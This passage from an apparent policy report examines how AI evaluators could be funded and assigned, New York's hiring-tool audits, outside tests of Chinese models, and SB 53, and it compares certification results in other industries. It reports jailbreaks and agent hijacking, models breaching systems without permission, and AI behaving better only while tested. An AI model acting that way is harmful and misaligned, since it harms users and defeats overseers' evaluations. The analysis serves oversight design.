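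Pooling money would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator. Duflo and colleagues point out that if the central fund had been Gujarat's only reform, plants could still have shopped for a favourable auditor. Pooling also would not help an evaluator that a developer refuses to let in. METR already takes no fee and still feels pressure to stay on good terms with developers.

The pool would also need protection from its contributors, because there are so few frontier developers that one could hurt every evaluator by threatening to withdraw. A compulsory levy based on revenue or computing power would be safer than voluntary donations, especially if the companies had no seats on the body that spent it. California's November report proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, the state's planned public cloud service, and the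 companies would still pay the auditors directly.

The same report recommends that the state consider having officials assign evaluators, rather than letting customers choose them. Hadfield, who co-wrote the report, is one of the main advocates of a market in private regulators. Such a market is compatible with state assignment if evaluators compete for the state's approval instead of the customers'.

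Assigning evaluators would stop developers from collecting three opinions and keeping the best, or from choosing an evaluator known for leniency. In the 100-system example, it would hold the flawed share at 10% instead of 16%. To reduce that share further, the state would need better tests or back-checks.

A purely random draw would work badly in AI because evaluators specialise, and a group that studies hacking could be assigned to assess whether a model helps people build biological weapons. Officials could instead draw at random from the qualified evaluators in each field, excluding those with conflicts of interest, but some fields may have only two or three. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Financial auditors have a similar problem, and Duflo and colleagues suggest giving them assignments that last longer than a year. An AI evaluator could serve a fixed term of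 perhaps two or three years, which the developer could not end early.

Officials can have conflicts of interest too. California would be assigning evaluators to some of its largest companies, which could lobby for lenient ones, while a hostile government could assign a harsh evaluator to a company it disliked. Publishing the list of eligible evaluators and choosing from it by public lottery would limit both kinds of abuse. The state would also need to set a fee that covers the work, since Gujarat's old prices were too low to pay for honest measurements.

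State assignment would achieve little without the compulsory testing that the November report recommends, because a developer could decline an evaluation if it disliked its assigned evaluator. But King notes that the FRONTIER Act would override new state rules on auditing and verification for catastrophic risks, while letting each developer hire a licensed IVO of its choice. If Congress passes the bill as written, California could lose the power to assign evaluators for these risks before using it.

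## What has happened where AI systems already had to be audited or certified?

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed an outside audit of any AI tool that has enough influence on their hiring, and they choose and pay the auditor. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls the city the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. China's national standard and California's SB 53 are newer and also have short records. Rules like these can lead companies to publish documents without changing their systems, or to change their systems without reducing harm, so the effects on documents, systems and harm each need separate evidence.

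### New York's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores or sorts candidates. An independent auditor must check each tool's output every year for differences between sexes and racial groups. The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3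 complies by publishing that score.

Other discrimination laws still apply, though, and a rejected candidate could use the published figure in court, so an employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it.

#### Few employers published anything

In late 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

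The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides another conclusion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

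The students may also have missed some documents. The emails turned up two more audits, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

Publication remained uncommon. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits and covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, but audits were also hard to track because employers often posted a new one at the same web address, erasing the earlier one.

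#### What the published audits reveal about the tools

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The second sample is larger and later, but the results may also differ because the first study counted ratios and the second counted audits. A single audit can report dozens of ratios, so many audits may contain a low one even if low ones are rare.

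The published results probably look better than the market as a whole. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many of the tools on sale, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They can't prove that employers hide bad results, but employers have a financial incentive to do so. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying the full amount, its expected fine for not posting is $5,475 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more.

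Some audits contain little information about the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. The law allows this when there are too few records. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so they would look fair on average however biased the tool was.

Most audits of real applicants had gaps. In 83% of all audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ further applicants might belong to it, the group's true selection rate lies between

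$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose 20 more people applied in the earlier example and all were women who did not state their sex. The selection rate for women could be anywhere from 33% to 50%, and their impact ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for every audit with enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could actually be below 0.8. This is the worst case, because the missing people probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

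Averages can conceal discrimination even with complete data. The law lets auditors pool applicants for different jobs, and even from different employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance ignores the difference between a pooled ratio and the ratio for a particular position. Here is how a tool could discriminate in two jobs and still get a perfect pooled score:

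| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Office job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Tools that give each candidate a score have a similar problem. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer with hundreds of applicants might interview only the top 10%. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The impact ratio is 0.85 at the median, which looks fine, but 0.70 among the top 10%.

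Companies still advertised their audit results, much like certificates, although New York never created one. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". An auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find a published audit in which it had failed anyone.

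#### The check on the city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

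That review was effectively a back-check, and like the back-checks in Gujarat, it revealed a large gap. The cause here was carelessness more than a conflict of interest. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

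Better enforcement of this kind would produce more complete paperwork. The department could have caught all 17 problems without learning whether any of the tools discriminated, unless the missing paperwork showed it.

#### Changes in use, and in harm

The law did change what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

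This is a change in how the tools are used, not in the tools themselves, and it could reduce or increase discrimination. A person might now give a fair reading to a candidate whom biased software would have rejected, or might be more biased than the software, and employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it, or just made it harder to monitor. More audits of the same kind would not settle the question without records from before July 2023 or from comparable employers outside the law.

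### Chinese models under outside tests

China's standard sets pass marks, which New York's law lacks. One way to check the standard would be to have someone else test models that passed it. The closest thing to such a test is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic.

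CAISI tried a common jailbreaking technique on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on the US models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

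These results don't show that the Chinese standard failed, because CAISI published them on 30 September 2025, a month before the standard took effect. The standard also applies to services offered to the public, which can add filters to a model. People who download the model and run it on their own computers don't get those filters, and downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. These users would therefore learn very little from Chinese approval of a DeepSeek service.

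Still, the jailbreak result shows a weakness any standard of this type could have. If the question bank for China's refusal test contains only plainly worded requests, a model could pass and then comply with 94% of similar requests when someone disguises them.

#### Different hazards, and an interested evaluator

The two governments also disagree about what counts as a hazard. China's list starts with violations of "socialist core values", while CAISI marked models down for repeating misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models did this four times as often as the US ones. On some political questions, an answer that satisfies a Chinese assessor would count against the model in CAISI's evaluation. Neither result shows whether a model is safe for other uses, such as treating patients in a Brazilian hospital.

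Results can vary by language too. According to NIST, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Passing a Chinese-language question bank might therefore not predict how the same model answers in English.

Jailbreaks are a better basis for comparison because both governments presumably want models to refuse help with fraud or malware. But CAISI is not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the Department of Commerce and a presidential plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the results that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

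The gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for generous scoring to explain. The choice of test is a more serious concern, because a jailbreak that works well on one developer's models may fail on another's. Some of CAISI's benchmarks are also private, so other laboratories cannot simply rerun them. An institute with no stake in the two countries' rivalry could resolve much of this by trying a range of jailbreaks on models from both.

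DeepSeek's R1-0528 was less capable at hacking, scoring 35.5 on the Cybench tasks compared with 73.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5. So although it was much easier to talk into helping an attacker, it would have been less help. A single label of "safe" or "unsafe" would hide this difference, and a buyer worried about hijacked agents needs a different test result from an official worried about skilled hackers.

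#### Tests since the standard took effect

Outside bodies have tested newer Chinese models since November 2025, but their published findings mostly concern capability. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The UK's AISI measured the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, using short tasks at four difficulty levels and longer attacks on simulated networks. The two institutes then worked together on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

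To find out whether developers improved their safeguards to meet the standard, someone would have to run the same jailbreaks on services from before and after November 2025, and on similar models whose developers did not have to comply. Measuring a model's hacking ability doesn't answer that question. If safeguards stayed the same while capability rose, a Chinese model could have become more dangerous while its registration remained valid.

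### The first year of California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires no outside audit, so it shows how much a state can require through disclosure alone. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and by default send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

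The law therefore changes what companies publish and report, but it is harder to say whether it changes how they run their systems. Each large developer writes its own framework, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the state AI bills that became law are the modest ones that mirror what the industry already does. A developer could comply fully with such a law and change almost nothing. The law still has some value, because a company that later wants to drop a safety practice would have to do so in public.

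Checking whether companies keep their promises is difficult. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers may help less than legislators hoped, because late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects (Winshell, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

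#### What the state learned

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see the law's main purpose as producing evidence. Officials who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed, so the law has companies disclose what they know and gives the government some power to check it. On this view, the law's first year should be judged mostly by how much the state found out.

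The Carnegie report says that risks once considered hypothetical were documented over the year, as models exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without permission. Incidents can rise even if SB 53 is working, so these don't prove that the law failed. If companies used three times as many agents and the law halved the rate of incidents per agent, the total would still rise by 50%. A good reporting law also increases the number of known incidents, because officials hear about ones that companies would previously have kept to themselves.

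But SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may leave out many of the cases officials now worry about. According to National Law Review's summary, a loss of control counts if it results in death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the incident might not count unless the agent stole a model's weights, deceived its developer to get around safety controls, or met another part of the definition. Singer and colleagues say California still has to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. The state's November proposals would widen the reporting duty, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

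Officials also proposed compulsory testing, so they had evidently accepted that disclosure was not enough. They reached that view after several alarming incidents, not by comparing developers covered by the law with developers that were not. New York and Illinois had already adopted similar frameworks by then, so comparing states is getting harder.

California at least has a reporting system to improve. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Researchers from Chinese institutions wrote the report with contributions from companies such as Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which have a stake in how governments judge AI regulation. The finding still matters for certification, because a country that doesn't record incidents can't tell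 whether its certified systems have fewer of them.

### Do legal requirements produce minimum effort?

It is unclear whether a stricter law would have improved New York's poor audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's registry law, thinks strong requirements can stop companies from testing their models only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that legal requirements create a problem of their own. He and his colleagues concluded that organisations that get an assessment just to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum. Assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

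CDT can point to many examples from New York. An employer that posts an audit of random scores has done the least it thought it could get away with. But Bauer-Kahan could fairly answer that the city required very little. Its law set no minimum score, allowed artificial data, let employers exempt themselves, and left enforcement to a department that overlooked most of the problems. New York's experience therefore doesn't show how employers would have responded to a demanding law.

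Gujarat's dirtiest plants probably cut their pollution because they feared closure, so firms can apparently reduce harm without much enthusiasm. If the minimum requirement is high enough, it doesn't matter much that companies only meet it.

This works best when lawmakers can define the minimum precisely. New York could require real applicants' data, separate results for each job, and a ratio at the cut-off the employer actually uses. But nobody can specify in advance what an evaluator should find when it looks for an unknown danger in a new model, so it needs engineers who will explain how the model works and mention what worries them. CDT's guidelines also call for audits to examine the incentives inside AI companies, and a hostile company could answer every question about those incentives truthfully without helping the auditor.

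Companies sometimes act on bad results even when no certificate is at stake, as OpenAI did when it suspended access to its long-running model after a limited trial. A law that turned such trials into a formality could do some harm. But the Belfer Center found so few documented responses to serious findings that relying on goodwill alone would be risky. A sensible law could prescribe the checks that are easy to specify. For the rest, it could require companies to give evaluators access and let the evaluators decide how to use it.

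Letting other experts see the work can also discourage minimum effort. Siegel-Singh, who favours pooled funding, wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality. New York's experience supports her, because Gerchick and colleagues found the random scores, missing applicants and overwritten reports by reading audits that employers had to publish. They recommend that employers also send every audit to a central public archive and keep old versions online. California's AB 1405 requires neither publication nor an archive, so if its auditors start taking the same shortcuts, outside researchers may have no audits to check.

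## Did certification improve safety in other industries?

Unlike AI audits, car safety ratings can be checked against a public record. Police and hospitals log thousands of crashes, so researchers can test whether highly rated cars protect people better. Researchers have also compared certificates with workplace injuries, insurance claims, hospital deaths and junk email. These comparisons exist mostly where outcome data happened to be available or a scandal forced an inquiry, so a handful of them cannot show how often certification works in general.

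### Crash tests and deaths on the road

Euro NCAP, a European programme, crash-tests new cars in a laboratory and gives them star ratings. Lie and Tingvall (2002) compared these ratings with injuries in real two-car collisions. Judged by severe and fatal injuries alone, cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating.

Collisions between two cars suit this purpose because both drivers are in the same crash. Let $x_1$ be the number of crashes that injure both drivers, $x_2$ the number that injure only the driver of the highly rated car, and $x_3$ the number that injure only the other driver. The relative risk in the highly rated car is

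$$R = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{x_1 + x_3}$$

With 40, 100 and 160 crashes of the three kinds, $R$ is 140/200, or 0.7, a 30% lower risk. The formula leaves out crashes that hurt nobody, which helps because the police may never hear of them. Researchers still have to adjust for weight, since people in the heavier car are usually less likely to be hurt.

This method also controls for much of the selection effect. Cautious people may prefer cars with more stars and drive them more slowly, but a lower speed makes a crash less severe for both cars. The method controls less well for the car's age. In later Swedish records, the risk of death was 40% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, give or take 16 percentage points, but the five-star cars were probably newer on average and may have been safer in ways the test didn't measure.

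Lie and Tingvall found no significant difference in minor injuries between cars with different star ratings. They also warned that the correlation between ratings and injuries may be weaker for individual models, so a buyer choosing between two particular cars learns less from the ratings than the average suggests.

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has found larger differences with its side-impact test. *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* compared drivers' risk of dying when another vehicle or object hit the left side of theirs:

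| Rating | Risk of death compared with a "poor" vehicle |
|---|---|
| Good | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 49% lower |

Driver death risk falls with each step up the side-impact rating scale, as expected if the test measures something real. The comparison controlled for driver age and sex and for vehicle type and weight. All the vehicles had side airbags, according to IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011), so the rating reflected more than whether a car had them.

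Results were similar when the researchers counted deaths per registered vehicle instead of per crash, which suggests that differences in crash risk don't explain them. People who buy well-rated cars might also be more likely to wear seat belts, but that tendency would have to be very strong to account for a 70% difference.

Ratings from a newer IIHS test, in which the front corner of the car hits a barrier, had a much smaller association with survival. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure covers all frontal crashes, many of which don't resemble the test. Nearly every vehicle now gets a good rating, so the rating barely helps buyers choose between new cars.

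The side test had a similar problem. In a later analysis, at least three-quarters of the vehicles were already in the "good" range on most of the test's measurements. But *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that the measurements still tracked the risk of death, which supported requiring better results. IIHS has since introduced a tougher version of the test. If it had kept only the final ratings, it would have had a harder time knowing what to change.

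All this is excellent evidence that the tests predict harm, but not that the ratings reduced it. IIHS credits its testing with making side-curtain airbags standard and the pillars between the doors stronger. That is plausible, because manufacturers want good ratings. But regulators and engineers were also making cars safer over the same years, and we can't observe what would have happened in America without crash ratings.

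### OHSAS 18001 and workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary standard for managing health and safety at work, and the newer ISO 45001 builds on it. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it required organisations to have certain processes and procedures but did not set a maximum number of injuries.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, matched certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. They also estimated that certification itself cut injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

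To separate the two effects, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time. Suppose injuries at certified sites fall from 10 to 7.2 per 100 workers while injuries at the matched sites fall from 10 to 9. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit certification with a 28% reduction. But some of that would have happened anyway, so the better estimate is

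$$1 - \frac{7.2/10}{9/10} = 20\%$$

This removes constant differences between the groups, but not differences that appear at the time of certification. For example, a factory might hire a new safety manager who applies for the certificate and also replaces the dangerous machines. The new machines would make the factory safer even without the certificate, but the estimate would wrongly include that improvement in the effect of certification.

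Record-keeping could bias the result in the other direction. Employers record injuries themselves, and a newly certified employer may start recording minor injuries it used to ignore. The true benefit would then be larger than 20%.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets and also found that safety improved after certification, especially where operations were complex and tightly linked. In Iran, only one of three certified companies improved its injury record, but three companies are far too few to overturn the US results.

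The 20% estimate suggests that managing risks properly can prevent some harm even without a product test, so it is harder to dismiss ISO/IEC 42001 just because nobody tests the model. But procedures for learning from accidents work only if somebody reports the accidents. A factory manager hears about it when an employee loses a finger, while an AI developer may never find out that its chatbot gave a stranger bad medical advice.

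### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme, begun in 2014, for basic protection against common internet attacks. It covers five technical controls, including firewalls. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certifier verifies the assessment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified*.

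In a speech marking the tenth anniversary of the Cyber Essentials certification scheme, published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim and concluded that "Cyber Essentials is working."

An earlier official figure, 80%, came from comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). That is better than comparing them with all organisations, but it doesn't adjust for how careful the organisations were before they applied.

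Selection could be severe here. The Record reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, out of more than five million that could have applied. The fewer than 1% that bothered are unlikely to be typical. If certification multiplies the risk of a claim by $e$, and applicants started with $s$ times the risk of everyone else, a comparison of the two groups shows only the product:

$$s \times e = 0.08$$

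Applicants must already have been about 12 times less likely to claim if certification did nothing, or about six times less likely if it halved their risk. A twelvefold difference seems too large to come from selection alone, so the controls probably do some good. The government attributes the whole 92% difference in claims to protection, but many combinations of selection and protection could produce it.

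The insurance may add to the difference. CyberSmart notes that many certification providers include insurance with the certificate, often for free. A small company that never asked for a policy might forget it had one and not file a claim after an attack, which would make the company look more secure than it was.

In a later press release, the UK government describes the same percentage as "92% fewer insurance claims" and calls it proof that the scheme works. The figure could refer to the rate of claims or the total number. If certified and uncertified organisations claimed at the same rate, the certified ones would still make about 99% fewer claims in total, because there are so few of them. The minister's wording suggests a rate, but publishing the number of policies and claims in each group would show whether it is one.

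The official evaluation that accompanied the speech included a survey. CyberSmart reports that 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. They may well be right, but their agreement doesn't show how many attacks the scheme prevented.

### Hospital accreditation and patient deaths

To receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, US hospitals must either be accredited by an approved private organisation or be inspected by a state agency. About three-quarters choose accreditation, and most of those pay The Joint Commission to accredit them. Medicare has a list of approved accreditors, much as California will have a list of approved AI evaluators.

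Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that used state inspection, covering about 4.2 million admissions of older patients. They adjusted for the patients' illnesses and for the hospitals' size, location and type:

| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
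| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, which slightly overstates their result. The difference for medical conditions had a p-value of 0.03, which missed the stricter threshold of 0.0125 they set because they were making several comparisons. If the difference is real, it amounts to four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, which is more than many medical treatments achieve.

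Still, selection should make the accredited hospitals look better. Hospitals with more money can more easily afford to prepare for accreditation, and they may have better results for other reasons. If so, the true benefit of accreditation is even smaller than the table suggests.

Selection could also have made the accredited hospitals look worse. Most of the state-inspected hospitals were rural, and about 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of those that The Joint Commission accredited. Large urban hospitals may receive patients who are sicker in ways that billing records don't capture. Statistical adjustment works poorly when the two groups overlap so little.

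The study also compared two kinds of oversight, so it provides little evidence about hospitals with none. State inspectors made unannounced visits every year, while private accreditors had to visit only every three years. If both kinds of inspection saved the same number of lives, the study would show no difference between them.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that accreditation cannot improve every aspect of quality, so researchers should measure the outcomes it is designed to improve. That is fair if accreditors name those outcomes in advance. Otherwise, when their hospitals do badly on a measure, they can claim accreditation was never meant to improve it.

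Hospital deaths seem to fall during inspections. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during unannounced visits by The Joint Commission with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Patients admitted during the week of a visit were less likely to die. Because each hospital is compared with itself, the result cannot come from better hospitals choosing accreditation.

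As Lam and colleagues note, the death rates then returned to their usual level. The staff were evidently able to keep more patients alive, but did so only while they were being observed. An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test would produce the same pattern, and its certificate would reflect only how it behaved during the test.

The rest of the evidence on hospitals is more favourable than Lam and colleagues' result. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, identified 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes, of which fifteen found a positive effect, five found no effect, and none found an overall negative effect. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after hospitals in South Korea gained accreditation.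 But treatment for both conditions may have been improving anyway, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that trend from the effect of accreditation.

The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, a rival that visits every year. Only one of 24 measures differed significantly, and with that many independent measures, chance alone would produce at least one such difference 71% of the time. The study compared simple averages without adjusting for other differences between the hospitals, but it gives no sign that yearly visits alone make patients safer.

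### Privacy seals on websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified how they handled personal data. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared the seals with automated tests of about half a million popular sites by the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's software on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

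| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without one | 528,457 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. One certified site belonged to a company that disguised its advertising software as a printer driver to prevent its removal. The result held after Edelman adjusted for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address.

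The selection effect is reversed here, because dubious sites have more need of a seal to win customers' trust than well-known shops do, and TRUSTe's requirements were easy to meet. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own statements and had revoked two certificates in ten years. Edelman estimated that the untrustworthy share of members rose from zero in 1998, when there were only a few dozen, to 3.4% in January 2006. He used the sites' 2006 behaviour to judge them in earlier years. The 3.4% covers all 1,554 members, including those outside his sample of popular sites.

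TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. This could be true even if Edelman is right, because certification can make sites safer and still leave them riskier than sites without the seal. Suppose 8% of applicants were untrustworthy and TRUSTe's demands reduced that to 5.4%. That would be a reduction of about a third, but shoppers would still have been safer choosing sites without the seal.

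The main weakness is that SiteAdvisor measured junk email and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict. A site could follow its privacy policy and still count as a failure because it sent 400 emails a week. Edelman replies that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, regardless of the rules behind it. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter checks, certified 287 sites, of which three (1%) were untrustworthy. Edelman credits it with some positive value, but luck alone would produce a result that good about 7% of the time. Among sites with downloads or email forms, his estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though not significantly so. The scheme had a backlog of applicants and later closed to new ones, so strict checking may have been too expensive to sustain.

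### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a European certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body (the EU's term for a designated certifier). According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), a notified body had to examine an implant's design as well as the manufacturer's quality system.

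PIP filled at least some implants with an undeclared silicone gel. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that more than 16,000 women had their implants removed by November 2013, although health officials in several countries did not think the implants were toxic or raised the risk of breast cancer.

Lawyers for the victims and distributors complained that TÜV Rheinland had never checked the implants. It was allowed to inspect without warning, but the European Court of Justice (2017) found that the rules gave notified bodies no general duty to do so, or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. TÜV Rheinland could therefore follow the rules and still miss the fraud.

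This is a single failure, famous because it went so badly, and there is no comparison group or rate of harm, so we cannot estimate from it how often notified bodies miss defects. A selection effect is unlikely to explain the failure, however, because European law required a certificate for every implant on the market, whether the manufacturer was careful or dishonest.

Courts have disagreed about whether the certifier should pay. One French ruling held TÜV Rheinland liable on the ground that a thorough enough inspection would have uncovered the fraud, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. The Versailles Court of Appeal cleared the company in 2021, and German courts dismissed claims against it in more than 240 decisions, the last in 2023. TÜV Rheinland's own *PIP breast implants* (2023) emphasises these rulings in its favour. A certifier would have trouble predicting from this record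 what carelessness might cost it.

### What might explain the differences

Five features could plausibly make certification work: a test that measures something close to the harm, outcomes frequent enough to expose a bad test, a stable product, unannounced checks, and liability for the certifier. A dash means the sources on a case don't settle the point.

| Case | Test close to harm | Frequent outcomes | Stable product | Unannounced checks | Certifier liable | Result |
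|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | 12% to 70% lower risk of death in IIHS tests |
| OHSAS 18001 | No | Yes | Mostly | – | – | About 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Cyber Essentials | Partly | Yes | No | – | – | 80% to 92% fewer claims, unadjusted for selection |
| Hospital accreditation | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | – | Little difference from state inspection |
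| TRUSTe seals | No | Yes | No | No | Disclaimed | Twice as many bad sites |
| PIP implants | No | No | On paper | No | Disputed | Fraud missed |

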